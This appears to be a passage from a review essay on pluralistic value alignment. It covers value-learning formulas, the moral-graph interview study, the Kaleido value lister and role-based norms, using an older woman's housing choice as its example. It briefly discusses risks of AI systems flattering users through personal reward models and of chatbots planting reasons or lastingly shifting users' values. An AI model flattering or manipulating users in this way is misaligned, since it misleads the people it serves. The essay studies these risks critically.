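Steering a model by group labels can lead to stereotyping. Spain's average concern for status is low, but many Spaniards care about status more than that average suggests. An assistant given only a user's nationality would underestimate how much status matters to them.

Dividing people into smaller groups describes them better but quickly leaves too little data for each group. The PLURAL researchers balanced their sample by sex, four age bands and three levels of education. That makes 24 groups, with about four people in each when a country has 100 participants. A model trained on so few people could easily attribute one woman's opinions to all educated women over sixty. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups agree, because a model that predicts differences on those questions is producing stereotypes.

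Personal models avoid group labels but could lead an assistant to flatter the user. If a woman approves of replies that praise her independence, her reward model will give such replies high scores whether or not they are true. Personal models could also entrench her old priorities. A summary based on answers she gave before a fall might lead the assistant to keep recommending the flat long after she has become afraid to live there. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the related risks that people will rely too much on these systems and lose skills.

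These are reasonable worries, but none of the experiments on personal models described here followed real users over time, so we can't tell how common either problem is. A developer can reduce both risks fairly easily. The personal reward should affect which home the assistant recommends, but not what it says about the chance of a fall. The assistant should also ask about her priorities again after a major event.

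### Who gets a say

The council could know exactly who wants what and still not know which building to pay for. Wu and Bodhwani point out that estimating what people believe and deciding how to act on it are separate tasks. If 5% of people hold a view, a pollster should report 5%, but someone chairing a public meeting might give that view much more than 5% of the time because nobody has heard it properly.

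LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices. A system can transparently pursue exactly the goal its designers intended in a way that serves one group and harms another. The older woman's assistant could model her priorities perfectly and still have to consider her daughter, who might have to give up a job to look after her. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, and that institutions must let the people affected contest how a system sets its goals.

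This is right about shared decisions, but the technical work is no less important. A council can't give proper weight to forty people who want to stay in their flats if its only evidence is a model's estimate that people in general mildly prefer care homes. When a decision mainly affects one person, there are also fewer competing interests to settle through governance, and the main difficulty is finding out what that person wants.

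### Needs, or opinions and style?

So far, these methods have mostly captured differences in opinion or taste. Poddar and colleagues simulated users who rewarded different qualities in a chatbot's reply. Mahbub and colleagues used differences between countries, parties and conversational styles. The PLURAL dataset comes closest to what people value, since its survey covers topics such as the importance of family, work and leisure. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes an earlier system for medical triage that steers by six moral attributes of decision-making, even though patients' needs are plainly at stake.

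*VISPA* (2026) warns that restricting a system to a single framework of values would erase distinctions between communities, and draws on a wider set. A broader list of values would help only partly, because people with different values can have the same needs. The 60 people who choose the care home and the 40 who choose the flat might all need company equally badly.

A personal summary could reflect differences in needs, because lonely people probably make different choices from people with many friends. Researchers could check this by separately measuring loneliness or the risk of falling and testing whether the summaries predict them. They could then follow the lonely people who make friends. A summary that reflects an unmet need for company should change as the need is met, whereas a taste for short, direct answers should stay much the same. The method would still miss anyone whose need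 has never affected her choices, like the kidney patient who had never heard of dialysis.

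## Learning what people's choices are for

People can often tell what someone values without having seen her choose it, as with the kidney patient and dialysis. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines should learn to do the same. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

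Most value learners can't make this kind of inference, because a utility function doesn't represent why a person values something. It can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* it helps her avoid flu. A learner that observes her getting vaccinated may infer that vaccination is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will move away from a coughing passenger.

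### What a flu jab is worth

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and Σ adds up the impacts on every other outcome x. His simple version of the impact works out as

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o))

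The first bracket is how much better or worse x is than its absence. The second is how much the person believes o changes the probability of x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and is indifferent to vaccination in itself.

| What Miriam believes | Flu risk without the jab | Flu risk with the jab | Value of the jab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine works | 20% | 8% | 12 |
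| She is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The vaccine does nothing | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| The vaccine causes flu | 20% | 30% | −10 |

Miriam dislikes flu equally in all four rows, yet she would seek the vaccine in one and avoid it in another. A learner that knows her beliefs can predict from her dislike of flu that she will get vaccinated, or infer from her vaccination that she dislikes flu. It can also work out the value to her of things she has never considered. Anything she thinks would cut her risk by five percentage points is worth 5 to her.

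The probabilities have to describe what a choice would cause. People who own walking frames probably fall more often than people who don't, but people don't refuse frames for that reason. De Font-Reaulx therefore uses the probability that a person would fall if she were to get a frame, which can be quite different from the rate of falls among people who already have one.

### Safety for the sake of independence

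This structure of means and ends is a hierarchy too, but unlike Maslow's, it differs from person to person and changes when someone's beliefs change. It is closer to Max-Neef's distinction between needs and satisfiers, except that a person's ends don't have to be needs.

The older woman's safety could serve her self-direction, for example. Suppose she values a fall at −10 and having to leave her flat at −50. She thinks handrails would lower her chance of falling this year from 30% to 10%. Since a bad fall might force her to move, she thinks they would also lower her chance of having to leave from 25% to 15%. The handrails are worth 2 for preventing falls and 5 for helping her stay, or 7 in total. (Counting only what she values for its own sake avoids counting anything twice.) The care home would lower her chance of falling to 5%, which is worth 2.5, but she would certainly leave the flat,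 a loss of 37.5.

She would therefore ask for handrails and refuse the care home. A learner that took safety to be her ultimate aim would model these choices as inconsistent. A neighbour might instead want to stay in her flat mainly for safety, because she knows where every step is and is less likely to trip. The neighbour would move as soon as somewhere safer came up.

The assistant can find out why the woman wants handrails by asking whether she would still want them if a fall could never lead to her losing the flat.

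### Are human values irreducibly complex?

De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. He is right that many of them derive from others. A model of human values doesn't need a separate entry for disliking scorpions, and a machine could infer that people don't want an unprecedented catastrophe without having seen them respond to one.

But these examples are easy because scorpions and catastrophes are bad for almost everything people care about. Cases in which a person's ends conflict are harder. Suppose the older woman had the same beliefs and the same two ends, but assigned −50 to a fall and −10 to leaving the flat. The care home would then be worth 12.5 − 7.5 = 5, and she would accept it. The formula doesn't determine which pair of numbers is hers, so the learner has to find that out some other way.

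Explanations of why people want things also stop at some point. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no reason for hating pain. De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that all such chains end in pain and pleasure, which would make human values simple. His list of things people value includes burgers, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger. Someone may want tigers to survive even if she will never see one, and a learner couldn't derive that from her wish to be healthy.

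The formula also gives every end a number on one scale and adds up the results, so it can't represent incomplete preferences unless it is extended. De Font-Reaulx has shown that a few ends can generate many preferences, which makes learning much easier, but he hasn't shown that the ends are in fact few or that they share a scale.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

If people's behaviour doesn't reveal their ends, a machine can ask them what those ends are. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused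 to do homework, and a user who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

The study uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what they cherish about the friendship.

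People seldom describe their values this way, so the GPT-4 chatbot could prompt them by asking what good thing a rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves, or whom they admired for it. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Participants could ask for changes to their card, and 97% ended up with one. The system then merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

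Participants next judged whether some values were wiser than others, and these judgements connect the cards. The study counts one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first makes clear what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. Participants agreed, for example, that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement. They recognised no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family life, which are different goods.

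The result is a moral graph, a network of 85 values connected by 100 arrows from less wise values to wiser ones. Each arrow is tied to a context. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if other arrows point to the value it starts from.

### How good is the moral graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and that 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, because people can think their value's position is fair without agreeing that the winning value is better.

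The process also scored better than two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, on a website where participants vote on one another's statements. Some of the difference may come from being interviewed, since people tend to like being asked about themselves.

The researchers hoped the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said they had had or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations produced it.

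The stories are a bigger problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a well-told story, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A good check would be to show half the participants a story in which the same character's values change in the opposite direction. If many of them also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would be very weak evidence of which values are wiser.

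The one full transcript in the paper raises a further doubt. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The conversation ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected twice, because she did not want it to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in what she considered false religions. The chatbot reassured her that the card covered only its dealings with her, and she accepted it for "fellow Christians". But the graph is meant to shape how a model treats everybody, so her approval is poor evidence that she endorsed the card's purpose.

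Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so their results cover what people thought of the graph, not how a system built on it would behave.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose a wider family of methods, which they call thick models of value. They object to representing values as preferences because a preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from conviction, addiction or social pressure. They also object to writing values down as plain text, as some AI companies do when they give a model a list of principles. For example, a model told to "be helpful" could respond to a student's take-home exam by supplying the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, and the instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful.

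A thick model restricts what can count as a value without choosing the values, much as a grammar restricts sentences without choosing what people say. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must have a certain subject or format, such as the criteria on a values card.
- It must come from real practice, for instance from someone's struggle with an actual moral decision.
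- It must pass a basic test of fitness, as honesty does by proving useful to many people in many situations.
- It must improve on another value, perhaps by correcting an oversight.

The last restriction would let a system distinguish moral progress from other changes in preferences. A record of preferences alone doesn't show how a society's rejection of slavery differs from a shift in taste.

Under this approach, the assistant would ask the older woman what she means by wanting to stay healthy. If she means having the energy to walk to the market with a friend, a home that adds a year to her life but has no market nearby would be a bad recommendation. The question is sensible, but a good social worker would ask it without a formal model. Edelman and colleagues' main worked example is the moral graph, and they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

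### Listing the values at stake

An interview took participants a median of 15 minutes, which is too long for everyday decisions. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built and released Kaleido, a language model that takes a one-line description of a situation and lists the values, rights and duties that bear on it. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, it might list honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in favour of it.

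The researchers had GPT-4 produce about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had submitted to an earlier system, then trained Kaleido on the results. Given a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, drops those it scores as irrelevant, removes near-duplicates, and estimates whether each remaining item supports or opposes the action. Small changes in wording can rightly change which items are relevant. Health is not usually relevant to Leticia kissing Marco, for example, but it is if Marco is ill.

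Sorensen and colleagues checked the output in several ways:

- Three people reviewed each item in a tenth of the GPT-4 data. All three called the item good in 91% of cases, and all three accepted its label as supporting or opposing in 87%.
- Reviewers suggested a missing value only 0.35% of the time. This may partly reflect how little effort it takes to leave a box empty.
- A further 613 Americans from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with the items for 100 situations. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, but everyone lived in one country.
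- In 200 test situations, people preferred the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4 58% of the time. Its lists were somewhat longer, and reviewers tended to favour long lists for coverage.
- For 20 situations that were plainly good or plainly bad, Kaleido did not invent any considerations on the other side.

Kaleido is much worse at judging how relevant each value is. The researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 items and compared the share who called each item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31, so the scores explain less than a tenth of the variation in people's judgements. Kaleido had learned to predict whether GPT-4 would mention a value, rather than whether people would consider it relevant.

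This matters if anyone uses the scores to make decisions. Sorensen and colleagues show how to multiply each value's relevance by its support (positive) or opposition (negative) and add up the results. Suppose the situation is "staying in her flat after a fall", and the system gives independence a relevance of 0.9 in favour, safety 0.9 against and company 0.6 against. The total is −0.6, so the advice is not to stay, and everyone described in those words would get the same advice. A user can remove a value by setting its weight to zero, but relevance doesn't measure how much a person cares about a value. Safety is relevant to the woman's decision even if she cares little about it.

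Kaleido is therefore more useful as a checklist. It could remind the assistant to ask about her daughter's job, and then she could say how much that matters to her.

### From preferences to the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most general case against treating preferences as the whole of value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the approach they criticise as the dominant technical paradigm. Apart from the problem of incomplete preferences, their main objections are these:

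- A preference says that one option is better but not why, so it is a poor guide to new options.
- Preferences change, and not only because people learn facts. Someone may take up an art in order to come to love it, or get used to an oppressive home. There may be no better-informed set of preferences for a machine to satisfy.
- They depend on other people, as when a parent's wishes depend on what her child wants.
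- They can be unacceptable. Expected utility theory tells a person how to pursue her preferences but not whether she ought to have them.

They suggest a three-stage model of how people decide. A person first evaluates her options by each of her values separately. She then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can in that context, perhaps leaving some options unranked. Finally, she chooses. The older woman's scores for safety, company and self-direction belong to the first stage, and all the rules for combining them belong to the second. A learner that modelled the stages separately could detect that she weighs safety differently when her grandchildren are staying.

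Whether an action is helpful depends on what the other person is trying to do, so a machine can't observe helpfulness directly, as it could a price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of concepts like helpfulness within a more structured model of human decisions.

Separately from this description of people, they argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They point out that much current training already works this way. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would like to receive themselves.

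Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending that one is best. It respects her values, lets them change without manipulating her, and refuses to harm other people for her benefit. These norms would stop the older woman's assistant from wearing her down with repeated offers of the care home, but the assistant couldn't use them to work out whether she would be happier with her daughter. They accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, so role norms can supplement value learning but can't replace it.

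Basing standards on agreement also has difficulties. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from living authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, on the principle that a standard must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Where people can't negotiate, a system could follow the norms they would have agreed on. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. The word "reasonably" is meant to prevent this, but agreement alone can't settle which objections are reasonable.

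### Reasons invented afterwards

People may not know why they do things. Some psychologists, including Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, hold that the reasons people give are usually not what caused them to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can still justify an action, and that a machine meant to act on what people can justify should take those reasons into account.

Suppose an older woman says she refuses to move into a care home because of her dog, but she is really afraid of change. If the assistant relies on her stated reason, it will find a home that takes dogs, and she will refuse that too. The assistant can test a stated reason by changing the thing she mentions and seeing whether her choice changes. If she keeps refusing, it should ask again, without concluding that she lied.

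An interviewer can also suggest reasons that people then adopt as their own. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what she accepted. The moral graph interviews carry the same risk. In the published transcript, the chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible makes the participant feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both. The effect may outlast the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that even short exchanges can change what people value.

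### Who chooses the vocabulary?

Klingefjord and colleagues don't count slogans and ideological statements as values, and look for a more personal value behind them. This often makes agreement easier, but the woman who called abortion murder was stating a moral conviction, and a card about helping people follow their own religion doesn't express that conviction, even in a milder form. The format is built around what people pay attention to, so it also works better for people who weigh considerations than for people who think certain things are simply forbidden. A model that relies on this format is misspecified for people whose values the format can't express.

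Ziems and colleagues note a similar problem in ordinary data labelling, where managers or clients often choose which values the annotators should apply. Language models add other distortions. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some of them conflate moral goodness, good grammar and economic value, three things people easily tell apart. Such a model might rate a participant's values lower because she writes badly.

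Preference learning has the same problem. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are endlessly many comparisons a person could be asked to make, and that whoever selects them needs some idea of what she might care about. To find out whether she values integrity, they have to think of asking whether she would keep a promise under pressure. With an explicit list of values, she can at least see what is missing and complain.

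### Reasons still need weighing

None of these methods removes the need to weigh one value against another. De Font-Reaulx's formula needs a number for each ultimate end, and Kaleido's relevance scores are a poor substitute for those numbers. The moral graph can sometimes replace two conflicting values with a third that balances them, but Klingefjord and colleagues excluded conflicts that participants couldn't resolve, which were about 4% of cases.

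Knowing someone's reasons can still make the weighing unnecessary. If the older woman prefers her flat to her daughter's house only because the house has no room for her dog, a kennel in the garden might solve the problem. If she wants the flat because she can decide for herself when to eat, sleep and have visitors, her daughter could offer her a separate entrance and a kitchen of her own. But she may value the flat itself because she has lived there for thirty years. Then no change to her daughter's house will make up for leaving the flat, and she will have to decide how much that matters.
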